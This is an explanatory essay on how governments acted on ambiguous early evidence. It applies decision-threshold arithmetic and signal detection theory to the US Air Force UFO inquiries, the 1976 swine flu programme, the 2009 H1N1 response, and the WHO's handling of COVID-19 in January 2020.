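# How institutions handled ambiguous early evidence: the start of the COVID-19 pandemic and unidentified aerial phenomena

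## What makes early evidence ambiguous, and the ways to get it wrong

Evidence is ambiguous when it fits both a serious explanation and a harmless one, and the available data can't show which is right. Governments face such evidence whenever a danger is new or rare. Two episodes have left unusually full public records of how they handle it. In the first weeks of 2020, health officials had to assess the new coronavirus that causes COVID-19 from a few dozen, and then a few hundred, reported cases. Since 2017, the US government has had to assess, and then publish, pilots' reports and sensor recordings of unidentified aerial phenomena (UAP, its term for what most people call UFOs) that it could not explain.

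Officials in both cases had partial data, one explanation that would require a large response, and many that would require none. A cluster of pneumonia cases might be the start of a pandemic, or a small outbreak that would die out by itself. An object on a Navy pilot's screen might be a rival power's aircraft, or it might be a balloon, a bird or a fault in the sensor. By March 2020 it was clear that the virus had caused a pandemic, but many UAP reports are still unexplained, and some always will be because the sensors recorded too little.

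Officials can go wrong in several ways. A miss is a failure to act on a threat that turns out to be real. A false alarm is an action against a threat that turns out not to be there. Both words describe outcomes, which officials could not know in advance. Underreaction means acting later or less than the evidence and the stakes justified at the time, and overreaction means acting more forcefully than they justified. Paralysis means leaving a question open for a long time without acting on it or collecting the data that would settle it. A sensible decision can lead to either a miss or a false alarm, and a sensible policy toward rare and terrible dangers will produce mostly false alarms.

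### The threshold for action

Suppose an official thinks a threat is real with probability p. Let F be the cost of a false alarm: idle factories, grounded aircraft, some lost credibility. Let M be the cost of a miss, meaning the harm that action would have prevented. (Harm that would happen anyway doesn't count, so M is small where nothing useful can be done.) Acting costs F if the threat is absent, which has probability 1−p, so on average it costs (1−p)F. Waiting costs M if the threat is real, so on average it costs pM. Acting is the cheaper choice when pM is larger than (1−p)F, which rearranges to:

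p > F/(F+M)

The right-hand side is the threshold for action. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/101, or just under 1%, so an official who is 98% sure that nothing is wrong should still act. Suppose officials face a hundred separate threats, each with a 2% chance of being real, and act on all of them. They will raise about 98 false alarms, for a total loss of 98F, and prevent about two misses, which would have meant a loss of 200F. Acting on all of them is therefore the right policy, even though nearly every action will look foolish afterwards.

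People often round a probability below 50% down to "no". *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* (Alexander, 2020) gives an example from cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them. People with no interest in it put its chance of working at 15%, and people who were signing up put it at 12%. The groups gave similar odds but differed in what they thought a small chance of a huge payoff was worth. An article in UnHerd applied the same reasoning to the early pandemic. It said that someone 90% sure it would not happen still thought there was a 10% chance it would, and that an 83% chance of survival doesn't persuade anyone to play Russian roulette.

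Officials usually start one step further back, with a prior probability and a new piece of evidence. The prior often comes from a base rate, which is how often reports of a given kind have turned out to be the serious thing. The weight of the new evidence is its likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the evidence is if the threat is real than if it is not. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a threat after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, a handbook chapter, works through the algebra from the payoffs of the four possible outcomes. In the notation used here, with p now standing for the prior, the official should act when:

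likelihood ratio > (F/M) × (1−p)/p

If M = 100F again and the prior is 5%, the required ratio is (1/100) × (0.95/0.05) = 0.19. Evidence with a ratio of 1 is uninformative, so a requirement of 0.19 means that the prior alone justifies acting. Officials could stand down only if the new evidence were more than five times as probable under the harmless explanation as under the threat. If the prior is 0.01%, the required ratio is (1/100) × (0.9999/0.0001), so the evidence has to be about 100 times as probable if the threat is real as if it is not. A sincere witness's puzzling sighting probably falls well short of that, because balloons and birds alone would also produce many sincere, puzzled witnesses.

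So with the same stakes and the same evidence, one official can be right to act and another right to do nothing if the base rates differ. The base rate is hard to estimate for something new. An official could compare a strange pneumonia with all pneumonia clusters, or only with those in which doctors find an unfamiliar coronavirus, and that choice could change p by a factor of ten or a hundred. The costs are guesses too, and the ratio of 100 is only an illustration. The rule is still usable because an official only needs to know which side of the threshold p is on, and that is often clear when the costs are very lopsided.

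Several signs can add up to strong evidence, but only if they are independent. Two signs with likelihood ratios of 10 each have a combined ratio of 100 if they come from separate sources, but much less if one repeats the other. A dozen news stories that trace back to one official's remark are roughly one piece of evidence, as are readings from two instruments that share a fault.

Under this rule, almost any rumour clears the threshold if M is large enough, but an office that receives thousands of rumours cannot act on them all. Including in F the damage each false alarm does to the next warning partly solves this problem. It also helps to choose among actions of different sizes, each with its own F and M. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, note that a decision maker can set two or three thresholds at once for a graded set of responses.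 Ordering more laboratory tests costs little and may be worth doing at one chance in ten thousand, while closing a border would require a higher probability.

### Trading misses for false alarms

Signal detection theory describes what happens when someone moves a threshold. It grew out of radar work in the Second World War (Scurich, 2022), and David Green and John Swets wrote a standard textbook on it in 1966. Its central idea is that harmless and serious causes produce overlapping ranges of evidence. Swets and colleagues illustrate this with glaucoma, which tends to raise pressure inside the eye. In their stylised example, healthy eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading between 10 and 40 could come from either. A reading of 30 is about twice as probable from a diseased eye as from a healthy one (a likelihood ratio of 2), and a reading of 20 is about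 half as probable (a ratio of 1/2). Any cutoff between 10 and 40 will miss some diseased eyes and flag some healthy ones.

A lower cutoff catches more sick people but also wrongly flags more healthy ones. Swets and colleagues give illustrative figures for breast cancer. Acting on a 5% probability of cancer catches 80 of every 100 cancers and wrongly flags 20 of every 100 healthy women, while acting on a 2% probability catches 95 and wrongly flags 50.

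The looser rule catches 15 more of every 100 cancers but raises 30 more false alarms for every 100 women without cancer. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the base rate. Among 1,000 women of whom 1% have cancer, the looser rule finds 1.5 more cancers on average and produces 297 more false alarms. If a missed cancer is 100 times as bad as a false alarm (M = 100F), the stricter rule is better. If 5% have cancer, the looser rule finds 7.5 more cancers and produces 285 more false alarms, so it is clearly better. The same arithmetic applies to air defence. NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command, loosened its radar filters in February 2023 and soon detected more objects.

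It is hard to set a threshold for rare, catastrophic threats, because their severity favours a low one and their rarity favours a high one. Landy says that airport baggage screeners and radiologists face this problem, and that people seem to be bad at choosing a threshold when the odds are far from even.

Only better data reduces both errors at once. In an experiment that Swets and colleagues report, six general radiologists read 118 mammograms in their usual way. Months later they read the same images with a checklist of features and a computer's estimate of the probability of cancer, which helped them get more information from the images. With false alarms held at 20%, the share of cancers they found rose from 67% to 80%. They could instead have kept finding 67% and cut their false alarms from 20% to 8%.

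Collecting data is an option alongside acting and waiting. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), by Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, replaced the single threshold for treatment with two. A doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat at once above the upper one, and test in between. Ambiguous evidence usually leaves an official in this middle zone. Paralysis, in its precise sense, is the failure to test there, when testing is worthwhile.

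Testing takes time, though, and some threats grow while officials wait. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, in which Blum and Paté-Cornell revisit Pearl Harbor, models an intelligence analyst who has seen some signals and can either alert a superior now or wait for more information. The right moment depends partly on how fast the crisis is moving. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, a US Army War College article, similarly argues that military plans should be based on ambiguous warning. It examines two historical cases in which commanders relied on getting a clear warning, with catastrophic results.

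### Signal, noise and hindsight

*Pearl Harbor* (Wohlstetter, 1962) is the best-known study of a missed warning. Before Japan attacked the American fleet in December 1941, US intelligence could read top-secret Japanese codes, and Washington could usually predict Japan's diplomatic moves. Wohlstetter argued that the signals (clues that pointed to the real danger) lay among a great deal of noise (clues that pointed elsewhere or nowhere). Critics had instead concluded that somebody was criminally negligent, or even that President Roosevelt had let the attack happen. Anyone can pick out the signals after an attack, but beforehand, Wohlstetter wrote, a signal is "obscure and pregnant with conflicting meanings".

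The 9/11 Commission quoted that passage at the head of its chapter *Foresight—and Hindsight* and found much the same pattern. Richard Clarke, who had coordinated counterterrorism at the White House, testified that a warning about suicide hijackings would have been one more speculative theory among tens of thousands of warnings, probably hundreds of thousands. That is a base-rate problem, but the Commission also found something closer to paralysis. A week before the attacks, Clarke was still asking senior officials whether al-Qaeda was "a big deal". Nobody had forced an answer by requesting a formal estimate from the intelligence agencies, which had produced none on terrorism since 1997.

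In the 1970s, Baruch Fischhoff tested how far knowing the outcome distorts later judgment. Fischhoff's essay *Hindsight bias* credits Wohlstetter's book as a strong influence. In the first experiment of *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a 1975 paper that a medical journal reprinted in 2003, students read a short account of an unfamiliar event, such as the British war against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and then gave a probability to each of four possible outcomes. Some students read only the account, while others also read a last sentence stating how the event had ended. Most of these endings were false.

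In all 24 comparisons, students who had read an ending thought it more probable than students who had not, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Those who read that the British had won gave that outcome a 57% probability, while those who read no ending gave it 34%. The endings also changed which facts seemed to matter. The detail that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" seemed important to students who believed the British had won, and much less important to students who believed the Gurkhas had.

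Asking people to set the outcome aside hardly helped. In a second experiment, students answered as they would have "had you not known what happened", but knowing the outcome still raised the probability they gave it by 9.2 points. In a third, students guessed the answers of other students who had not been told the outcome, and the increase was 8.7 points. An inquiry into an official's decision has much the same task as that third group, because it knows the outcome and must judge how things looked to someone who did not.

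Attempts to replicate the work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists one success (Chen and colleagues, 2021, with 890 participants) and two failures (2024 and 2025). The success was the largest test of the second experiment and found a medium-sized effect. The bias is probably real, since many other studies have found it in other settings, but Fischhoff's exact figures are less reliable than the direction of the effect.

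Even a moderate hindsight bias can change how a decision made near a threshold is judged. Fischhoff estimated that hearing an outcome roughly doubled the odds people gave it, with a larger effect for outcomes that had seemed unlikely. Suppose an official reasonably put a threat at 0.7% when the threshold for acting was 1%, and so waited. If the threat turns out to be real, a reviewer whose sense of the odds has doubled will see about 1.4% and call the decision an underreaction. The bias also works in the other direction. Once an object turns out to be a balloon, that explanation seems to have been obvious all along, and the people who took the object seriously look gullible.

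The fair way to judge a decision is by the evidence available when it was made. The 9/11 Commission asked whether its insights "would really have been meaningful at the time", given what people could reasonably have known or done. For an outbreak or a sighting, that means establishing which facts existed on the day, who had them, what probability they supported, and what harm could have come from acting or from waiting. The available evidence has to include data that officials could easily have gathered but didn't. Otherwise an office could excuse any decision by deliberately not collecting evidence.

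The most useful evidence for such a test is a probability that somebody wrote down before the outcome was known. The Winton Centre's *It's the ignorance, stupid* reports that on 20 February 2020 a group of "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in Philip Tetlock's forecasting research, gave a 3% chance that the WHO would report more than 200,000 coronavirus cases a month later. The count passed 200,000 by then. The forecast looks bad, though a single event can't prove that 3% was wrong. Even a 3% chance was enough to justify acting if a miss would do more than about 32 times as much harm as a false alarm. An official who thought the ratio was only 20 could reasonably have waited.

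## 1947 to 2009: what earlier alarms had taught officials

When Navy pilots' sightings reached the newspapers in 2017 and a new coronavirus reached Wuhan's hospitals in 2019, officials in both fields already had a long history of alarms that had come to little. The US Air Force had spent 22 years investigating flying saucers. Health officials had run huge influenza campaigns in 1976, against a pandemic that never came, and in 2009, against one that was milder than they had feared.

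### Flying saucers, 1947 to 1953

On 24 June 1947 a private pilot, Kenneth Arnold, reported nine disc-shaped objects flying near Mount Rainier in Washington State at more than 1,000 miles per hour. Newspapers covered the story widely, and many similar reports followed. In January 1948 the Air Force opened its first inquiry, Project Sign, which considered whether the objects were Soviet weapons or craft from another planet. It evaluated 243 reports and found no conclusive evidence for or against the existence of unknown aircraft, according to the *Report on the Historical Record of U.S. Government Involvement* (2024) by the All-Domain Anomaly Resolution Office, the Pentagon's current UAP office.

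Project Grudge, which replaced Sign in February 1949, was more dismissive. The physicist Edward Condon, who later led a study of the subject for the Air Force, quotes Grudge's findings in *UFOs*, the study's historical chapter. Grudge's staff blamed the reports on misread ordinary objects, "a mild form of mass-hysteria and war nerves", hoaxers and "psychopathological persons". They wanted bases to forward only reports that clearly pointed to realistic technology. The Air Force closed the project that December and ran a publicity campaign to persuade people that nothing unusual was going on.

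In September 1951, a radar operator at Fort Monmouth, New Jersey, was showing a set to visiting officers when it picked up something that seemed faster than any jet then flying. Investigators later used the operator's own timings to show that it was moving at about 400 miles per hour, an ordinary speed for a jet. Students there tracked another strange target the next day, probably because of the weather. Investigators thought the earlier report had primed them to see one, so the two sightings were far from independent evidence. The case reached the head of Air Force intelligence before anyone had explained it, and he ordered a larger inquiry, which became Project Blue Book in March 1952.

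The next month the Air Force told its bases to telegraph sightings to the Pentagon, and *Life* magazine asked whether the saucers came from outer space. Reports rose from 169 in 1951 to 1,501 in 1952, with 536 in July alone. Condon could not tell whether people were seeing more things or just reporting more of them. A 1952 CIA evaluation covering 250 of the July reports became public in November 2026 (Richardson, 2026, *Pentagon releases eighth batch of declassified UFO files*). On 19, 20 and 27 July, radar screens around Washington, D.C. showed unexplained blips. The Air Force sent up interceptors, which found nothing. Civil aviation investigators later confirmed that temperature inversions, layers of warm air above cooler air, commonly produced such blips.

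In *A Die-Hard Issue*, a history based on CIA files, Haines (1997) writes that the agency's director, Walter Bedell Smith, thought there was one chance in 10,000 that the phenomenon threatened the country, and that "even that chance could not be taken". By the rule in the previous section, a probability that low justifies acting only if a miss would be about 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm. Missing a Soviet attack would easily be that much worse than wasting a few days of scientists' time, which is roughly what the CIA then used.

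The Robertson Panel, five scientists under the physicist H. P. Robertson, met in January 1953 and spent 12 hours on the sightings. They found no evidence of a direct threat and thought most, if not all, of the cases had ordinary explanations. But they feared that irrelevant reports would clog military communications, and warned of "being led by continued false alarms to ignore real indications of hostile action". CIA staff also thought the Soviet Union might deliberately set off a wave of sightings before an attack.

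This was a reasonable worry, since a warning system occupied with balloons is more likely to miss bombers. The panel proposed training pilots and radar operators to recognise mirages and meteors, which would have produced better data. It also proposed "debunking" through television, films and popular articles, which would have reduced public interest and with it the number of reports, good and bad alike. Finally, the panel suggested watching private UFO groups for subversive activity.

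Condon found no sign that officials ever carried out either remedy. They did keep the panel's report and most case files secret, and Condon's history describes this as a serious mistake because it fed the belief in a cover-up. Yet the same study concluded that there had been no secrecy, only a sensible delay in releasing data. Officials were also protecting a real secret, the U-2, a spy plane that the CIA flew from 1955 at far higher altitudes than any airliner. Blue Book investigators who knew about the plane gave the public other explanations for the sightings it caused.

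Haines cites CIA officials' estimate that secret reconnaissance flights accounted for over half of all UFO reports from the late 1950s through the 1960s. Blue Book's investigators usually used ice crystals and temperature inversions as cover stories for these flights, but Condon's table of Blue Book's classifications shows no more than six cases a year under mirages and inversions between 1953 and 1965. Unless the investigators filed the flights under other headings, the estimate is probably much too high.

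### The reporting stigma and the end of Project Blue Book

The official explanation of 1949 implied that anyone who reported a saucer was mistaken, overexcited, lying or ill. By the end of 1952, Blue Book's astronomical consultant had interviewed 44 professional astronomers, five of whom had made sightings themselves, and found an "overwhelming fear of publicity". The consultant wrote that a single headline about an astronomer seeing a flying saucer would make colleagues see that astronomer as questionable.

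These interviews took place before the Robertson Panel met, so the panel can't have created the stigma, though its recommendation to debunk the subject is unlikely to have weakened it. The Air Force received more reports after the panel, about 600 a year from 1953 to 1969 compared with about 170 a year from 1947 to 1951. The stigma more likely reduced the quality of reports than their number. Ridicule hurts pilots and astronomers more than most people, so it tends to silence the best observers first. The remaining reports are weaker, which makes the ridicule look more deserved. This is an inference, but it fits the interviews, in which the astronomers became interested almost at once when the consultant described some of the truly puzzling cases.

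The U.S. Air Force's *UFO Fact Sheet* (1985) lists 12,618 UFO reports from 1947 to 1969, of which 701 remained unidentified. Its yearly figures add up to these totals and show that 303 of the unidentified reports were from 1952. The unidentified share was about 11% before 1952, 20% in that year and 3% afterwards.

The figure of 701 understates how many reports investigators could not explain, because Blue Book had a separate category for reports with too little data to judge. Condon's table for 1953 to 1965 lists about 1,300 cases in that category and about 250 as unidentified, together roughly a fifth of those years' reports. Even so, the Air Force never found a case that pointed to a threat, which gave later officials a base rate for threats close to zero.

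Condon led the last inquiry, an 18-month study at the University of Colorado that cost the Air Force $325,000. In *Conclusions and Recommendations*, he found that 21 years of UFO study had added nothing to scientific knowledge and that more would probably add nothing either. He argued that scientists had had ample opportunity to look into the subject and had individually decided it was unpromising. The 1952 interviews cast some doubt on that, since the astronomers mostly hadn't heard about the puzzling cases and were afraid to be seen taking an interest. Condon also urged teachers to give no credit for schoolwork based on UFO books. A National Academy of Sciences panel endorsed the study, but Swords argues in *For the Scientific Study of UFOs* that political and social pressures had settled its conclusions in advance. The Air Force announced the end of Project Blue Book on 17 December 1969.

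Condon's conclusions also contain the best argument against closing Blue Book. Condon wrote that confidence that the reports posed no threat rested on the Air Force having examined each one as it came in, and thought ordinary intelligence work could continue to do that without a special unit. But the All-Domain Anomaly Resolution Office counts a gap of about 40 years between Blue Book and the next investigation programme. Without an office to receive and compare reports, the old base rate became outdated as aircraft, drones and sensors changed. The next programme, which began in 2009 and had $22 million in funding, did little to make the subject respectable, because its contractor also looked into "shadow figures" and "creatures" at a property in Utah. In 2021 US intelligence officials still listed stigma among the reasons for their shortage of data.

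### Swine flu, 1976

Health officials learned a different lesson, about the harm that acting can do. The main account is *The Swine Flu Affair*, a 1978 study by Richard Neustadt, a scholar of the presidency, and Harvey Fineberg, a doctor. They wrote it at the request of Joseph Califano, then the new health secretary, and interviewed most of the people involved.

In January 1976 many recruits at Fort Dix, an Army camp in New Jersey, fell ill with respiratory infections. One refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. On 12 February the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) identified swine flu in four of the men, including the one who had died. By early March investigators knew of 13 sick men and the one death, and blood tests suggested that up to 500 recruits had caught the virus. They had looked for person-to-person spread elsewhere in New Jersey, at other Army camps,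 in other states and, through the World Health Organization (WHO), abroad, and found none.

The outbreak still frightened them. Experts believed that a virus of this type had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 500,000 Americans, and few people under 50 had any antibodies to it. Leading specialists expected a pandemic whenever a markedly new flu virus appeared, and one of them had calculated from the epidemics of 1946, 1957 and 1968 that pandemics came every eleven years. Vaccine had reached Americans too late in 1957 and 1968. Officials had been holding workshops since 1971 on how to do better, and this time they had a warning before the next flu season.

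CDC's outside advisers met on 10 March. Most of them privately put the chance of a pandemic somewhere between 2% and 20%, but nobody said a number aloud. One adviser, Russell Alexander, wanted to know what evidence should make officials stockpile the vaccine instead of injecting it, and got no answer. Three days later David Sencer, CDC's director, wrote a memo that described a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu and called the decision "go or no go". When the health secretary, David Mathews, asked for the probability, an official replied that it was unknown. Mathews took that to mean more than zero, and thought this was enough:

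- If the pandemic came, an administration could not tell voters that it had declined to spend the money because the chance was only 2% or 5%.
- On 15 March Mathews wrote to the budget director that the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976".

Within five days, officials had come to treat a chance of perhaps one in ten as a certainty. President Ford, who later said that "you ought to gamble on the side of caution", announced on 24 March that the government would seek $135 million for enough vaccine for everyone in the country.

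Officials were not wrong to act on a small probability. Nearly every adviser's estimate of the chance of spread was above 1%, roughly the threshold for acting when a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. Few of the advisers expected anything as deadly as 1918, though, and Neustadt and Fineberg point out that a 2% chance of a 2% chance is very long odds. The officials' main mistake was to treat ordering the vaccine and giving it as one decision. Manufacturers grow flu vaccine in eggs, so they needed an order within weeks, but officials didn't have to decide in March whether to inject 200 million people.

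Sencer's staff had an argument for deciding to produce the vaccine and to administer it at the same time. Immunity takes about two weeks to develop, and air travel could carry the virus across the country before a stockpile reached anyone. Vice President Rockefeller suggested asking military logistics officers whether they could vaccinate everyone in two to four weeks. That would have tested the assumption with little effort, but nobody followed up.

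Vaccination began on 1 October, nearly eight months after the discovery at Fort Dix, and there had still been no second outbreak. That should have considerably lowered everyone's estimate of the chance of a pandemic, but the plan set no point at which officials would reconsider. On 11 October three people over 70 died shortly after getting their shots at the same Pittsburgh clinic, and nine states suspended vaccination. CDC then explained that 10 to 12 of every 100,000 people aged 70 to 74 die on any given day, so some would inevitably die soon after a shot. Neustadt and Fineberg thought that officials should have expected such deaths and warned the press in advance.

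Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare and occasionally fatal paralysis, did turn out to be a real danger. A Minnesota doctor reported a case in November, and more soon followed there and in Alabama and New Jersey. CDC found that vaccination multiplied the risk by about eleven, to roughly 1 in 105,000, with a 1 in 2 million risk of death. Among the 40 million or so civilians vaccinated by then, those rates imply about 380 cases and 20 deaths. That harm would have been tiny compared with a pandemic like that of 1918, but the pandemic hadn't come, and only one new case, in Missouri, had no direct link to pigs. Officials suspended the programme on 16 December, and mass vaccination never resumed.

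Ordering vaccine in March was defensible, though the alarm proved false, but starting mass vaccination in October was an overreaction. Both decisions hurt the people involved. Califano replaced Sencer early in 1977, and more than a year later Neustadt and Fineberg wrote of the participants that "cheeks flush, brows furrow, voices crack".

### The 2009 pandemic and its critics

In March and early April 2009 another influenza virus of swine origin, H1N1, appeared in Mexico and the United States. Within weeks it spread between people to more than 30 countries, according to the National Academies' *Workshop Overview*. This was much stronger evidence than officials had at Fort Dix. In April the WHO declared its first public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), the formal alarm under international health rules, and on 11 June it moved to the top level of its pandemic scale. The scale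 measured how far a virus had spread, not how severely it made people ill, so the top level sounded more frightening than the disease turned out to be.

In *Handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (2010), the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe accused the WHO of having "vastly overestimated" the threat. It complained of wasted public money and unjustified fears, and raised concerns that drug companies had influenced major decisions. It objected that the WHO would not publish the names and interests of its emergency committee's members, and feared that lost confidence in health advice "may prove disastrous" in a later, more severe pandemic.

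Harvey Fineberg, who had co-written the study of 1976, chaired the committee that reviewed the WHO's response. In 2011 the committee reported that it had found no evidence of malfeasance, and said that critics should judge decisions by what people knew when they made them. It agreed with the Assembly that the WHO had been wrong to keep the membership of its emergency committee secret and had handled its definition of a pandemic badly. It also warned that the world was ill prepared for a severe pandemic. The CDC later estimated that the virus had killed between about 150,000 and 575,000 people in its first year, most of them under 65. The threat was therefore real, and any mistake was about its severity.

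### Did these alarms make officials cautious in 2020?

The embarrassments of 1976 and 2009 may have slowed the response to COVID-19, but some earlier links of this kind are better documented. In 1976, officials were thinking of the late vaccines of 1957 and 1968. In February 1977, when Califano had to decide whether to release the remaining flu vaccine for high-risk patients, the lessons of 1976 led to a broader panel of advisers and a meeting open to the press and public. The U.S. Air Force's *Unidentified Flying Objects and Air Force Project Blue Book* (1995) states that the Air Force based its decision to close Blue Book partly on Condon's study.

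The case that earlier alarms held officials back in 2020 is mostly inference. The Assembly's warning was a forecast about the public's trust in health advice, not about officials' willingness to give it. Showing that officials were held back would take minutes, emails or testimony from 2020 in which someone gave 1976 or 2009 as a reason to wait. Similar hesitation isn't enough, because officials who had never heard of Fort Dix would also have hesitated over the economic cost of closing a city.

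The years in between also fit the theory poorly. If 1976 had made health officials timid, they should have hesitated when the next swine flu arrived in 2009, but the WHO and the US government both acted quickly. In 2015 an independent panel criticised the WHO for waiting too long to declare an emergency over Ebola in West Africa. That was the WHO's most recent rebuke before COVID-19, so an official in January 2020 who wanted to avoid the last mistake had a reason to move early.

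## December 2019 and January 2020: the first month of the outbreak

Doctors in Wuhan, a Chinese city of 11 million people, began to see unusual pneumonia cases in December 2019. The WHO heard about them on 31 December and declared an international emergency on 30 January. The most detailed public account of that month is *COVID-19* (2021), by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, a group of outside experts who reviewed the global response. The panel read internal WHO correspondence and interviewed officials, and it acknowledged that it had the benefit of hindsight.

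### The first cases and the leaked notices

Later tests found COVID-19 in 41 patients whom Wuhan hospitals had admitted between 16 December and 2 January. Many of the early patients had been to the Huanan Seafood Market, but some had not. On 26 December, doctors treated a woman who had visited the market. Her husband and son had not been there, but their chest scans showed patterns similar to hers. They might have been exposed to the same source somewhere else, or she might have infected them. In the Panel's view, nobody had definitive evidence of human-to-human transmission in December, but by the end of the month there were signs that it was likely.

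The laboratory evidence was clearer. The Congressional Research Service's chronology *COVID-19 and China* cites a report by the Chinese news organisation Caixin that hospitals had sent samples to commercial laboratories in late December. Several laboratories replied that the samples indicated a new coronavirus, and one, BGI Genomics, had sequenced the virus's genome by 26 December. The obvious comparison was SARS, a coronavirus disease that infected 8,096 people in 2002 and 2003 and killed 774 of them.

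On 30 December the Wuhan Municipal Health Commission sent hospitals two "urgent notices" about the pneumonia, and internet users posted them online within minutes. The same day Ai Fen, head of emergency medicine at Wuhan Central Hospital, sent colleagues a photograph of a patient's laboratory report that was positive for SARS. A few hours later Li Wenliang, an eye doctor at the hospital, shared it with former classmates. The photograph alerted Chinese journalists to what the notices might mean. On 3 January the police reprimanded Li for spreading false statements. Li had misidentified the virus, which was a relative of SARS, but he was right that it was dangerous. He died of COVID-19 on 7 February, aged 33.

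News of the outbreak reached the WHO by three routes on 31 December:

- Taiwan's disease control agency saw media reports and emailed the WHO to ask for more information.
- ProMED, a website that collects reports of outbreaks, posted a machine translation of a Chinese news story about the notices.
- The WHO's office in China saw a public bulletin in which the Wuhan commission described 27 cases.

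All of this information came from the Wuhan commission. The three reports together were therefore strong evidence that the notices were real, but they were hardly better evidence of how dangerous the disease was than one report would have been.

Officials in Taiwan, which is not a WHO member, later presented their email as a warning of human-to-human spread because it mentioned that patients were in isolation, but the Panel describes it only as a request for information. On 31 December Taiwanese officials began boarding flights from Wuhan to check passengers for fever and pneumonia before they got off. By 1 January both Taiwan and Hong Kong had announced that they would screen incoming travellers, according to the Independent Panel's *How an outbreak became a pandemic*, the companion to its main report. Checking a few planes took so little effort that it was justified even if the threat was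 unlikely, and memories of SARS, which had hit the region hard, probably made the threat seem more likely there than elsewhere.

### What the international rules required

The International Health Regulations are a binding agreement among 196 countries. Governments rewrote them in 2005, after China had waited more than two months to report SARS. A country must assess an urgant health event within 48 hours, then notify the WHO within 24 hours if the event might be a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), which the WHO first declared in 2009. It must notify the WHO if the event meets at least two of four criteria: it has a serious impact on health, is unusual or unexpected, carries a significant risk of international spread, or carries a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions. The country must then keep sharing information, including laboratory results and numbers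 of cases and deaths.

The WHO can also ask a government to verify unofficial reports, and the government has 24 hours to respond. The process began this way in this case, and the Congressional Research Service thinks China may have failed in its duty to notify the WHO first. It is less clear whether China answered in time. The Panel dates the formal request for verification to 3 January, the day Chinese officials briefed the WHO on 44 cases. But Michael Ryan, who ran the WHO's emergencies programme, dated it to 1 January, which would make the answer a day late.

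Declaring a PHEIC is a separate step. The event must be extraordinary, pose a health risk to other countries through international spread, and potentially need a coordinated international response. The WHO's director-general, then as now Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, decides after hearing from a committee of outside experts, to which the affected country can present its case. A declaration lets the director-general issue temporary recommendations, which countries don't have to follow.

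In 2020 the Regulations had only one level of formal alarm, the PHEIC. The director-general could either declare one or not, even though the evidence about a new disease usually changes gradually.

### Two weeks without "clear evidence"

The WHO announced the cluster on Twitter on 4 January and alerted every government the next day. The Wuhan Institute of Virology had already sequenced the virus on 2 January, and China's national disease control agency did so on 3 or 7 January, depending on the source. A team under Yong-zhen Zhang of Fudan University finished its sequence on 5 January and submitted it to GenBank, a public database. The team posted it on an open website on 11 January, and only then could scientists elsewhere use it. Chinese agencies shared their own sequences later that day.

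Official statements in those weeks were reassuring. *Comparing the Scope and Efficacy of COVID-19 Response Strategies in 16 Countries* quotes Wang Guangfa, an expert Beijing had sent to Wuhan, as saying around 11 January that the spread was "controlled" and that an epidemic "can be avoided". The Wuhan commission reported no evidence of person-to-person transmission. On 14 January the WHO repeated on Twitter that Chinese investigators had found "no clear evidence" of it. The WHO also warned throughout that such transmission was possible, and it recommended precautions for health workers.

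The statement that there was "no clear evidence" of transmission was literally defensible, but how reassuring it was depended on how thoroughly investigators had looked. Finding no infections after tracing and testing hundreds of people who had been in contact with patients would have been good evidence that the virus rarely spread between people. But Chinese scientists had a test only from about 10 January, and without wide testing of contacts, investigators would probably have found no clear evidence whether or not the virus was spreading. In signal detection terms, the lack of clear evidence had a likelihood ratio close to 1.

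The Panel thinks the WHO should have reversed the burden of proof. The WHO's standard practice was to base its advice on the balance of existing evidence. The Panel argues that, for a new respiratory virus of this type, the WHO could have told countries to assume human-to-human transmission unless evidence specifically indicated otherwise.

The evidence then changed quickly. On 13 January Thailand confirmed the first case outside China, a woman who had flown from Wuhan on 8 January. Japan reported a case two or three days later. On 19 January the WHO's regional office for the Western Pacific reported limited transmission between people, and on 20 January Chinese experts confirmed on national television that the virus was spreading between people and had infected health workers. On 21 January the regional office wrote that it was "now very clear" that there was "at least some human-to-human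 transmission" (Medical Xpress, 2021).

### An estimate from three travellers

On 17 January, *Report 1* from Imperial College London (Imai, Dorigatti et al., 2020) estimated the number of cases in Wuhan from those found abroad. The estimate indicated that the official count was too low. By then Chinese officials had confirmed 41 cases in the city, while Thailand had found two infected travellers and Japan one.

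The method treats air travellers as a sample of the people in Wuhan. Its steps are:

1. About 3,301 people a day flew abroad from Wuhan's airport, which served about 19 million people. On any given day, then, a person in the area had a 3,301/19,000,000 chance of flying abroad, or about 1 in 5,756.
2. An infected person could travel before anyone detected the illness. Imai and colleagues put this window at 10 days: five or six days from infection to symptoms, and four or five more until a hospital detected the case.
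3. The chance that any one case would turn up abroad was therefore about 10 in 5,756, or 1 in 576.
4. If one case in 576 turns up abroad, three cases abroad imply about 3 × 576, or roughly 1,730, in total.

The published estimate is 1,723 people with symptoms by 12 January, with a 95% confidence interval from 427 to 4,471. (The small difference from 1,730 comes from rounding, and apparently also from leaving out the three travellers.) The interval is wide because the estimate depends on only three people. Imai and colleagues also showed how the answer changed with the assumptions:

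| Assumption | Estimated cases | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1,723 | 427–4,471 |
| The airport served only the city's 11 million people | 996 | 246–2,586 |
| A window of 8 days instead of 10 | 2,155 | 535–5,590 |
| Two cases abroad instead of three | 1,149 | 190–3,549 |
| Four cases abroad instead of three | 2,298 | 712–5,341 |

Even the lowest figure, 190, was more than four times the official count.

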